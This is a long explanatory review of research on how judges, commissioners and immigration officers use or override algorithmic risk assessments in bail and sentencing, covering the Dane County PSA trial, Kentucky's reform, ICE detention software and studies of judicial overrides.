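The 1,891 cases were about 40% of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases, with two years of follow-up. In its summary, Danser, Greiner and colleagues report that the PSA moved commissioners modestly towards its recommendations.

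The change was larger than average for some defendants. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30% of these cases. The prosecutor and defense lawyer could also see the PSA, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

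These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New arrests or other new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, and say neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County. Among those who spent at least a day out of jail, the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly as the score increased. In the New Mexico study, by contrast, appearance rates fell steeply as the score increased.

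The other explanation is that cash bail had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same either way. If that is right, a commissioner with a perfect forecast could have prevented misconduct in at most about 5 of every 100 cases.

The low deterrent effect also complicates the error counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would be rearrested on a signature bond, even if that person would also be rearrested after posting cash. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for outcomes under both decisions would require stronger assumptions. Their error rates therefore measure how well decisions match a forecast, which is not quite the same as how much good the decisions do.

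### Could the PSA have done better alone?

The PSA never decided cases by itself, but researchers can work out what it would have recommended in each one. Comparing those recommendations with the commissioners' decisions depends on the cases where the two differed.

The outcome is known when the commissioner chose a signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail, but if the commissioner required cash against a recommendation for a signature bond, nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the same difficulty with loans. A lender's records show whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether applicants its staff rejected would have repaid if an AI system had approved them.

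Researchers can still set limits on the answer by assuming the best and the worst about the unknown cases. The group without the PSA had 89 such cases. If all 89 people would have been rearrested on a signature bond, the commissioners were right every time. If none would have been, the PSA was right every time. The difference between the two error rates can vary by about 19 percentage points across this range. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining information from both groups.

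It is easier to tell whether the PSA or the commissioners would have imposed more needless cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people in this group to whom commissioners gave signature bonds. The commissioners required needless cash bail from at most 89 people for whom the PSA would not have recommended it. If more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail, even if the commissioners' total was as high as 89.

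Ben-Michael and colleagues found significantly more needless cash bail under the PSA alone, mainly among men and non-white people, but no significant overall difference in how many people it would have wrongly given a signature bond. The PSA was harsher in general, recommending cash bail in about 36% of all cases, while commissioners deciding without it required cash in 25%.

The researchers conclude that the PSA alone would have been less accurate than the commissioners. For new arrests, that conclusion depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. The commissioners were clearly better only if needless cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. When the two errors were weighted equally, the comparison was inconclusive. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests in the 2024 version. The PSA alone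 was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

Some of the harshness came from Dane County's policy. A more lenient formula using the same scores would have recommended cash bail less often and might have compared better with the commissioners. The trial shows that this combination of scores and policy would have been a poor replacement for the commissioners, but not that every use of the scores would be.

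Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the PSA would help commissioners. The best rule they found was to provide it only when the missed-court and new-arrest scores were both fairly high and the person had a violence flag. Even this rule would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases.

Finally, they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 would also have required needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. Much stronger models have been released since, so the result is of limited use for judging current systems.

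### Kentucky's reform and its erosion

The Dane County analysis of errors covers one year, while Kentucky's records cover several. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines the state's 2011 law, which introduced the release recommendations and required judges to consider the risk assessment when setting bail.

In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's (2020) account of the study. The increase was greater for people with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

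The number of people who left jail rose much less than the number released without money bail, partly because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased. The law made some progress toward the legislature's goal of reducing money bail, but it did not lead judges to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, relaxed their bail practices more than judges in urban counties. The statewide average therefore hides large differences between counties in how much the same law and risk assessment tool changed decisions.

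Even when the reform's effect was largest, judges seem to have rejected about half of the recommendations for release without money bail. The recommendations covered about 90% of defendants, but an estimated 45% were released this way. This estimate is rough because it adds Stevenson's 13 points to Albright's pre-law figure of 32%, and the two studies use different samples.

In Kentucky, the recommendations were more lenient than existing practice, and when judges overrode them, it was mostly to require money bail. Dane County's recommendations were harsher than existing practice, and commissioners there mostly used overrides to avoid requiring money bail. In both places, decisions stayed fairly close to what they had been without the recommendations.

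Stevenson's study isolates the cause less reliably than a randomised trial would, because it compares periods before and after the law, and other things also changed, including the switch to the PSA in 2013. Some of the erosion could have had causes other than judges losing interest. Albright's later study separates the effect of the recommendations from other changes at the time of the law.

Results were similar in Virginia, where a sentencing instrument identifies low-risk people for diversion from prison or jail. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges varied greatly in how they used the instrument and often did not divert the people it identified. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded in a report for the American Constitution Society that risk assessment had not meaningfully reduced incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia.

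### What the reviews found

Other places have reported better results. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the PSA in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court appointments or new criminal charges. But the county had used a different instrument before and introduced other policy changes along with the PSA, so the scores may have contributed little to these results.

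Many studies have this kind of problem, and combining them does not remove it. *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements, and release* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the pooled results linked the use of instruments to less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

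An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the instrument, and a value below 1 means the odds are lower with it. If courts would otherwise have locked up half of a group, a ratio of 0.63 would mean they locked up about 39%. If 30% would otherwise have reoffended, a ratio of 0.85 would mean about 27% did.

Those improvements would be useful, but the instruments may not have caused them. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. In *Disparate impact of risk assessment instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the instruments affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but they too found few high-quality studies.

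Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more weight on the Dane County trial because of its design. In their 2026 review, they conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. Judges often override the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2024 study that the influence of algorithmic recommendations fell over time.

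Experiments outside court have had similar results. In a 2019 experiment that the review describes, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another experiment from the same year, people who received a score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm.

The review was not based on an exhaustive literature search, and its authors warn that their choice of studies may have affected the conclusions. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and concerns a few tools. The authors also say they cannot tell whether a more advanced tool would have had a larger effect.

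They also treat the trial's null result as good evidence that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That reading is reasonable, since the adherence rate rose by less than six points. The trial is weaker evidence against a small improvement in accuracy. It also tested only one instrument in one county, where the scores may have predicted poorly.

### Are judges rubber-stamping the scores?

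Dane County's commissioners did not routinely rubber-stamp the PSA's recommendations, that is, approve them without examining the case. If they had, nearly all the decisions they made with the PSA would have matched its recommendations, and they would have required cash bail in about 35% of those cases instead of 26%. Kentucky's judges also rejected far too many recommendations for routine rubber-stamping to be plausible.

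Judges can override recommendations often without reviewing cases carefully. A commissioner who gave everyone a signature bond without reading a single file would have matched 65% of the recommendations in the group with the PSA and overridden the other 35%. An auditor who saw only the override rate might think this commissioner was unusually independent. Judges who follow their old habits can produce the same pattern, because they may be ignoring both the score and the details of the case.

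The averages also don't rule out deference in particular cases. When people scored 5 for new arrest, commissioners required small amounts of cash bail noticeably more often if they had the PSA. Some may have learned something useful from the score. Others may have thought a signature bond was appropriate but been uncomfortable signing one under a printed warning of high risk. Both would appear in the data as a move towards the recommendation.

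Automation bias means, more narrowly, following a system's output when other available information shows that it is wrong. A direct test would have to find cases where the recommendation was wrong and the file contained evidence of the error, then check whether judges noticed. Neither the Dane County trial nor Stevenson's Kentucky study did this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi can fairly say that the research has not found over-reliance, but the studies would have detected it only if it was common enough to shift overall decisions. A study of overrides in a mid-Atlantic city came closer to testing whether judges catch errors, by comparing judges' results with the algorithm's.

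The trial may also have encouraged commissioners to rely less on the PSA, because they decided half of their cases without it and so regularly practised making the decision unaided. A judge who sees a score in every case from the first day gets no such practice, and might come to depend on the scores more.

Dane County moved to that arrangement soon after the trial. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo from the month the trial ended, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The memo came four years before the final report. With a score in every eligible case, the county no longer had a comparison group, so it could count how often commissioners followed the PSA but could not estimate how often they would have made the same decision without it.

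## Why do judges follow or reject a recommendation?

A recommendation can affect a judge by providing new information about the defendant's risk or by changing what happens to the judge if the decision turns out badly. The difference matters for human review because a judge who follows advice to avoid blame has the same reason to follow it when it is wrong.

Researchers can rarely separate these effects, since most courts introduce scores and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced them years apart.

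### A recommendation with no new information

Kentucky judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the June 2011 law added a recommendation of release without money bail. If judges used advice only to estimate risk, the recommendation should hardly have changed their decisions.

Albright tested this with about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013, a period when the scoring formula did not change. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. She dropped the cases this affected so that a change in who reached jail would not be mistaken for a change in how judges behaved.

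Her first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Here, the law provided a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants did, a relative increase of about 50%.

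The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was an estimated 14.8 percentage points, from a starting rate of 60%, for defendants with 0 points, and 10.1 percentage points, from 18%, for those with 13.

### Defendants on either side of the cutoff

Albright's second method, differences-in-discontinuities, focuses on defendants near the cutoff. People with 13 points and people with 14 are about equally risky, but after June 2011 only those with 13 were recommended for release without money bail. Defendants just below the cutoff were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be granted release without money bail.

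Part of that gap existed before the law, when it was 6.5 percentage points. Judges already heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cutoff and "high" for those just above it, who were also more likely to have prior felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the levels and the recommendations at the same time, so the 6.2 points could include an effect of the levels. To measure this, Albright compared release rates on either side of the line between low and moderate risk (scores of 5 and 6), where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap was 9.9 points after the law and 7.9 before it. If judges who heard the level always responded to it in the same way,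 judges were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

So at most a fifth of the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could be included in her estimate. That effect was at most 8.1 points, because four-fifths of it could not exceed the earlier 6.5-point gap. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants near the cutoff, a relative increase of 30 to 40%.

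This range is less certain than it looks. The calculation treats the estimated gaps as exact, but the estimates from before the law are based on less than three months of data. It also assumes that judges used the risk level equally often at both cutoffs.

Albright's simplest test avoids most of these assumptions. She looked at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no points because they had no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no pending case. This group made up 7% of cases. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points. A judge who knows these facts learns almost nothing more from the words "low risk", so the increase can hardly have come from judges changing their minds about how risky these people were.

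### What a mistake costs the judge

Albright explains the result with a model of a judge who wants to avoid blame. The judge requires money bail when

*P*(detention) × *C*(detention) < *P*(misconduct) × *C*(lenient mistake)

The left side is the chance that the defendant stays in jail after the judge requires money bail, multiplied by the resulting damage to the judge's reputation. The right side is the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested after release without money bail, multiplied by the damage to the judge's reputation from having released them. The model includes no other consequences for the judge. If a defendant posts bail and is then rearrested, the judge's reputation doesn't suffer, because requiring money looks like the right decision.

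A made-up example shows how a recommendation affects the judge's decision in the model. Suppose half of defendants stay in jail when the judge requires money, and a detention does 1 unit of harm to the judge's reputation while a lenient mistake does 4. The judge will require money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5% (0.5 × 1 ÷ 4). Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so the judge can say that the decision followed state policy. If this halves the harm from a lenient mistake to 2 units, the threshold rises to 25%. The judge would now release a defendant with a 20% risk without requiring money, which the judge would have required before, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

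The model depends on the fact that people can see a judge's lenient mistakes more easily than harsh ones. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If requiring bail was a mistake, no record will ever show it, but if the judge had released him and he had then committed a crime, the mistake would have been obvious. Albright told McKay that after the 2011 law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

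A recommendation can also make leniency riskier for the person who decides. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### Is it really blame?

The Kentucky data rule out the idea that recommendations matter only because they help judges predict misconduct. They do not show that blame is the reason, and Albright says only that her results are consistent with it. Judges might instead have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, and some might have disliked having to give the officer a reason for refusing. Either motive would have led to the same rise in releases.

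The blame explanation also does not fully account for the reform's later history. Most of the rise that Stevenson measured did not last, even though a judge in 2015 could point to the legislature's policy as easily as a judge in 2011. The protection may have been weaker than judges first thought, or part of the early effect may have come from a sense of duty that wore off. Albright's data end in June 2013, too early to settle this.

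Elections offer a more direct test because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing a defendant's risk score. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so there is no sign that the extra public attention helped judges use the recommendations better.

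These judges' exposure to criticism clearly affected how often their decisions matched the recommendation, although some of them may have become harsher as the vote approached and would have detained more people with or without a tool.

### When immigration officers lost the option of release

A change in the opposite direction took place at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Its officers use risk assessment software to decide whether to detain people during immigration cases. Until June 5, 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. From that day it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and after the change. Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

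ICE officers could still release people against the recommendation, but they rarely did. As the software came to recommend detention in more than 90% of cases, officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors offset part of this increase by overruling officers' release decisions more often.

The halving resembles Albright's result, but it does not prove that the recommendation itself was responsible. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time and also made the software refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Hausman says the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations cannot be separated using the data. Officers may have detained more people because the software rated them riskier.

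ICE officers also differ from judges because they have bosses who can reverse their decisions. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no court where judges have so rarely released people whom a tool recommended detaining, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

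The pattern continued in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, according to an inspector general's audit described by the trade publication HSToday. The auditors sampled 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not adequately justified 71% of them. An agency has good reason to want written justifications, but an officer who expects auditors to check releases that go against the tool has one more reason to detain.

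### Does seeing a score make people care more about risk?

Kentucky's law shows that a recommendation can change decisions without changing anyone's estimate of risk. A score without a recommendation might do the same, by drawing attention to risk and away from other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or job. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this in an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans.

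If people who see a risk score detain a defendant more often, they may think that he is riskier, or they may think that the same risk matters more. Comparing decisions with and without a score cannot distinguish these explanations, so Green and Chen also needed to estimate how risky participants thought each defendant was. Asking each participant to predict the risk before deciding would have made everyone think about risk. Green and Chen therefore asked some participants only to predict and others only to decide. In each group, some saw a score from 0% to 100% and some did not. Nobody saw a recommendation. Green and Chen used the average prediction for each defendant, with or without the score, to estimate the risk that the deciding participants perceived.

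Among participants who judged defendants, showing the score improved predictions a little and made decisions depend more on risk. Each 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. At a perceived risk of 30%, showing the score lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points, but at 60% it raised the chance by about 9. Overall detention fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%, though the gap between Black and white defendants widened.

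The loan results are harder to reconcile with the idea that advice only informs. Participants who saw the score put applicants' chance of default at 24.3% on average, compared with 38.5% without the score. They should therefore have approved more loans, but the rejection rate was about the same (23.1% with the score and 22.1% without it). They were more cautious at any given level of perceived risk. At 30%, the chance of rejection was 18.8% with the score and 8.7% without it.

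Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had made decisions with a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The participants were not judges, and their decisions did not send anyone to jail. The method also averages participants' predictions. People without a score probably disagreed more about each defendant's risk, and averaging hides that disagreement, which could make their decisions look less sensitive to risk than they were. Green and Chen argue that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident. Averaging also would not easily explain why participants became more cautious about loans at nearly every level of risk.

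In Albright's model, the advice changes the consequences a reviewer faces for a mistake. In this experiment, it changed how much weight people gave to risk, without their noticing. Both suggest that reviewers don't simply add the tool's information to their own.

### The reasons judges give

Interviews can show whether judges looked at the tool at all, which the statistics leave out. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing instrument that the state introduced in July 2020. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

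The instrument estimates the risk of a new conviction by adding up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, but judges do not see the score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows the words "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a background report on the defendant. If the risk is in between, the form shows "NA". An earlier design showed the score and how the defendant compared with others. The state's sentencing commission removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

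Most of the judges ignored the instrument because they had no use for it. They already had settled habits. Some ordered a report in every case that went to trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, because in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. Following the advice could also keep a defendant in jail longer, since a report can take 60 days or more. One judge refused to hold a defendant for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so."

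Many judges also knew little about the instrument. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Another judge was attending an online training session in the background during the interview.

Distrust came third. About half of the judges worried that a formula ignores a defendant's humanity, and some thought the instrument was racially biased or worse than an experienced judge. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But judges usually raised these objections later, when Pruss asked about concerns, and those who raised them often wanted more data at sentencing. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a different, more detailed tool that the county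 already used.

Many of these judges had never seen the instrument's advice, and most of the others thought it answered a question they weren't asking. This differs from the usual idea of algorithm aversion, in which people see a machine's advice and reject it although it is better than their own judgment. Pruss interviewed only 17% of the judges approached, but those who agreed were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The study offers less evidence about how judges would treat a visible score, because this instrument did not give them one.

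### Scores as justification

Judges who see scores may use them for purposes that have little to do with prediction. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges relied on the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, depending on which problem they faced.

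One problem was time. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said a high score made him look for the reasons behind it to see whether he agreed. But he also described opening a file in a hurry and going straight to the number: "I don't have time to go through all the file." In that situation, the score replaces the evidence he would need to check it.

Judges also rejected scores that did not match their own view of the case. "Judge Garcia" rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. She also ordered the detention of a man with a low score who was charged with using a gun with an extended magazine. The instrument leaves out the weapon, which is relevant but also tends to provoke a strong moral reaction. Esthappan found that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to decide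 when to believe a score. The interviews cannot show whether Garcia's overrides made anyone safer.

Fear of public criticism was a third reason. Judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. "Judge Hall" admitted using the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. In the courtroom that Esthappan observed, judges opened most hearings by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from a score, they began with "despite" and briefly assessed the case.

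Esthappan found that judges risked criticism if they released someone against a score and that person was rearrested, but faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. Albright built almost the same assumption into her model. Esthappan concludes that the scores mainly helped judges justify punitive decisions, although Hall's example shows that they can also protect a lenient one. Because Esthappan's study relies mostly on judges' own accounts, it cannot measure how often scores served either purpose or whether they changed the outcomes.

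Human review is harder to audit because people tend to justify decisions after making them. A judge who has already decided to detain a defendant can cite a high score as the reason or dismiss a low one because of the charge, and either written explanation would look like careful use of the tool.

### Which mistakes a reviewer has reason to correct

If blame matters as much as Albright's model and Esthappan's interviews suggest, the safest choice for a judge depends on what the tool recommends.

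| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Possible mistake | Who is likely to be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Defendant misses court or is rearrested | The judge and whoever set the recommendation |
| Release | Detain | Needless detention | Usually no one, because it stays hidden |
| Detain | Detain | Needless detention | Usually no one, because it stays hidden |
| Detain | Release | Defendant misses court or is rearrested | The judge alone |

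A judge who overrides a recommendation for being too harsh takes the full blame if the defendant is rearrested, while overriding one for being too lenient carries almost no personal risk. Human review should therefore correct more of the tool's lenient mistakes than its harsh ones, even if judges are equally good at spotting both.

ICE fits this prediction closely, and Kentucky's judges also mostly used overrides to be stricter. But Dane County's commissioners mostly overrode the PSA to be more lenient, in line with their existing practice. Local habits can evidently outweigh the fear of blame, at least where the stricter option is often a few hundred dollars of bail rather than certain detention.

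Sharing the blame can also make a reviewer follow wrong advice. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation that judges calculate from the offense and the criminal record. Compared with similar cases, judges gave longer sentences when a calculation error had made the recommendation too high and shorter ones when an error had made it too low. The judges were allowed to depart from the guidelines and, in principle, had the information to notice the error.

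Reviewers can therefore have full legal power to disagree with a recommendation and still have good personal reasons not to. Requiring an explanation only when they override it, as Kentucky did, gives them another reason to follow it.

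## When a judge overrides a score, is the judge usually right?

Judges who override a score are usually wrong, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), the most direct study of the question. About 90% of bail judges in a large American city had more pretrial misconduct among the people they released than the city's risk assessment tool would have had at the same release rate. The other 10% did better than the tool. Court records contain only half of the information needed for this comparison.

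### Comparing a judge with a tool

Suppose a judge and a tool each sort the same 100 defendants, and each would release 80 of them. They agree on releasing 70, of whom 8 go on to miss court or face a new arrest. They differ on 20 others:

- The judge releases ten people whom the tool would detain. Four of them commit misconduct.
- The judge detains ten people whom the tool would release. Two of them would have committed misconduct.

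Under the judge's decisions, the misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Under the tool's, it would have been 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The overrides therefore raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

In the example, the judge is "usually right" if more than half of the overrides are right. Six of the ten lenient overrides were right, because those people stayed out of trouble, but only two of the ten harsh ones were. The judge was right in 8 of the 20 cases, which is fewer than half, so the overrides did more harm than good.

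This judge would have trouble noticing the problem, because later court records would show the four people who got into trouble after a lenient override but not the eight whom the judge detained needlessly. The judge would learn from experience to be harsher, even though most of the mistakes came from being too harsh.

The comparison is fair only if the release rates match. A judge who releases fewer people than the tool would may have a lower misconduct rate just from being stricter, without being any better at telling people apart. Angelova and colleagues therefore moved the tool's cutoff for each judge until the tool would have released the same share of defendants as that judge did. They then calculated

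*D* = *M*(judge) − *M*(tool)

where *M*(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who committed misconduct, and *M*(tool) is the share who would have done so if the tool had chosen whom to release. A positive *D* means that the judge did worse.

This separates disagreement with the forecast from disagreement with the policy attached to it, the two reasons for an override. Suppose a judge thinks the tool's cutoff is too lenient and releases only the 70 people with the lowest scores. The judge overrides ten recommendations, but *D* is zero because the judge ranked the defendants exactly as the tool did.

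### The outcomes nobody sees

In the example, court records would show that four of the judge's ten picks committed misconduct. The judge kept the tool's ten picks in jail, so the records would not show that two of them would have committed misconduct if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

Researchers can't safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. A judge may have detained someone because of information the score doesn't include, such as a threat described in the file, and that person may be riskier than released people with the same score. The assumption rules out the skill that the researchers want to measure.

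Angelova and colleagues tried assuming the best and then the worst about the people in jail, as in the Dane County analysis, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful. The share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed this range by using the differences between judges. About 60 judges took turns in a court that ran day and night, so a defendant's judge depended mostly on the time of arrest. Within the same kind of shift and period, strict and lenient judges received similar defendants, so when a strict judge detained someone, a more lenient colleague had probably released someone similar.

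The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants whom the tool would release at a given cutoff, whatever the judges did with them.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants whom the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line then gives the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the whole group.
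4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, and compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate.

In the invented example, the tool would release 80 people. Suppose judges who release 80% of such people see a misconduct rate of 11.5%, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 12.5%, or 10 of the 80 people. Eight of the ten are among the 70 people the judge and the tool both release, so the other two must be among those the judge detained.

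The answer is an average for a group. Researchers can estimate that two of the ten detained people would have committed misconduct, but not which two, so they can't say whether any particular override was wrong.

The weak point is that the line extends beyond the judges in the data. In this city the extension was fairly short, because many judges released most of the defendants whom the tool would have released. When the researchers instead stopped the line at the most lenient judge and set limits on the possible outcomes for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool.

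### What the overrides did

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The detailed figures here come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, which has the same 90% and 10% as the published version.

Judges received a written report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The report recommended detention for anyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

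On average, the misconduct rate among defendants a judge released was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rate. That difference is about 15% of the average misconduct rate of 15.9%.

A rough calculation turns this into a success rate for overrides. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so 2.4 points is about two extra people committing misconduct. If the 18 overrides per 100 cases were split evenly between harsh and lenient ones, about 7 were right and 11 were wrong. This estimate pools all the judges and ignores the small difference between their release rate and the tool's, so the true figure could be somewhat different. Still, the finding that 90% of judges did worse than the tool does not mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

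An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than chance, meaning that releasing the same number of defendants at random would have led to less misconduct. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

The comparison with chance depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%, so the estimate implies that detained defendants were less risky, with a rate of about 9%. But the estimate has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, and at the upper end, about 20% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct. So judges could still have detained riskier people on average.

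The tool itself did only slightly better than chance. Among the defendants it recommended releasing, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%, less than a point below the rate for everyone. About half of the judges' 2.4-point disadvantage comes from judges doing worse than chance, and the rest from the tool doing better than chance. Angelova and colleagues also tested a more advanced machine-learning model, which would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points. About 95% of judges did worse than that model.

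The researchers point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than the judges achieved. By the same estimates, though, total misconduct would have risen, from about 13 of every 100 defendants under the judges' decisions to about 15 if all had been released. A city might still think it worth accepting about two more cases of misconduct per 100 defendants to keep 17 people out of jail.

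Judges also differed greatly from one another. At the same release rate, a judge near the bad end of the range had a misconduct rate 6.6 points higher than one near the good end. These differences persisted over time, which luck alone would not explain. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose earlier record predicted a result one point worse than the tool's was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to be reliable, so a court would find it hard to give discretion only to the judges who use it well.

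### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who probably did worse than the tool and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, so no one could have told from a judge's override rate which group the judge was in.

Experience, a law degree, political party and past work as a prosecutor didn't distinguish the better group of judges from the others either. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, but they tested several characteristics and only this one was significant, so the result could be due to chance.

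The two groups also treated the facts in the tool's formula similarly. At the same score, for example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole. The difference between the groups seems to come from how they used information outside the formula.

To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone, then compared the results of the actual and predicted decisions. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than the predicted ones, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was useful, while the weaker judges' actual decisions had worse results. The misconduct rate under the weaker judges was 3.5 points higher than under the tool, and their predictable use of the tool's inputs accounted for only 0.7 of those points. Most of the gap came from their use of private information, or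 from noise they mistook for it.

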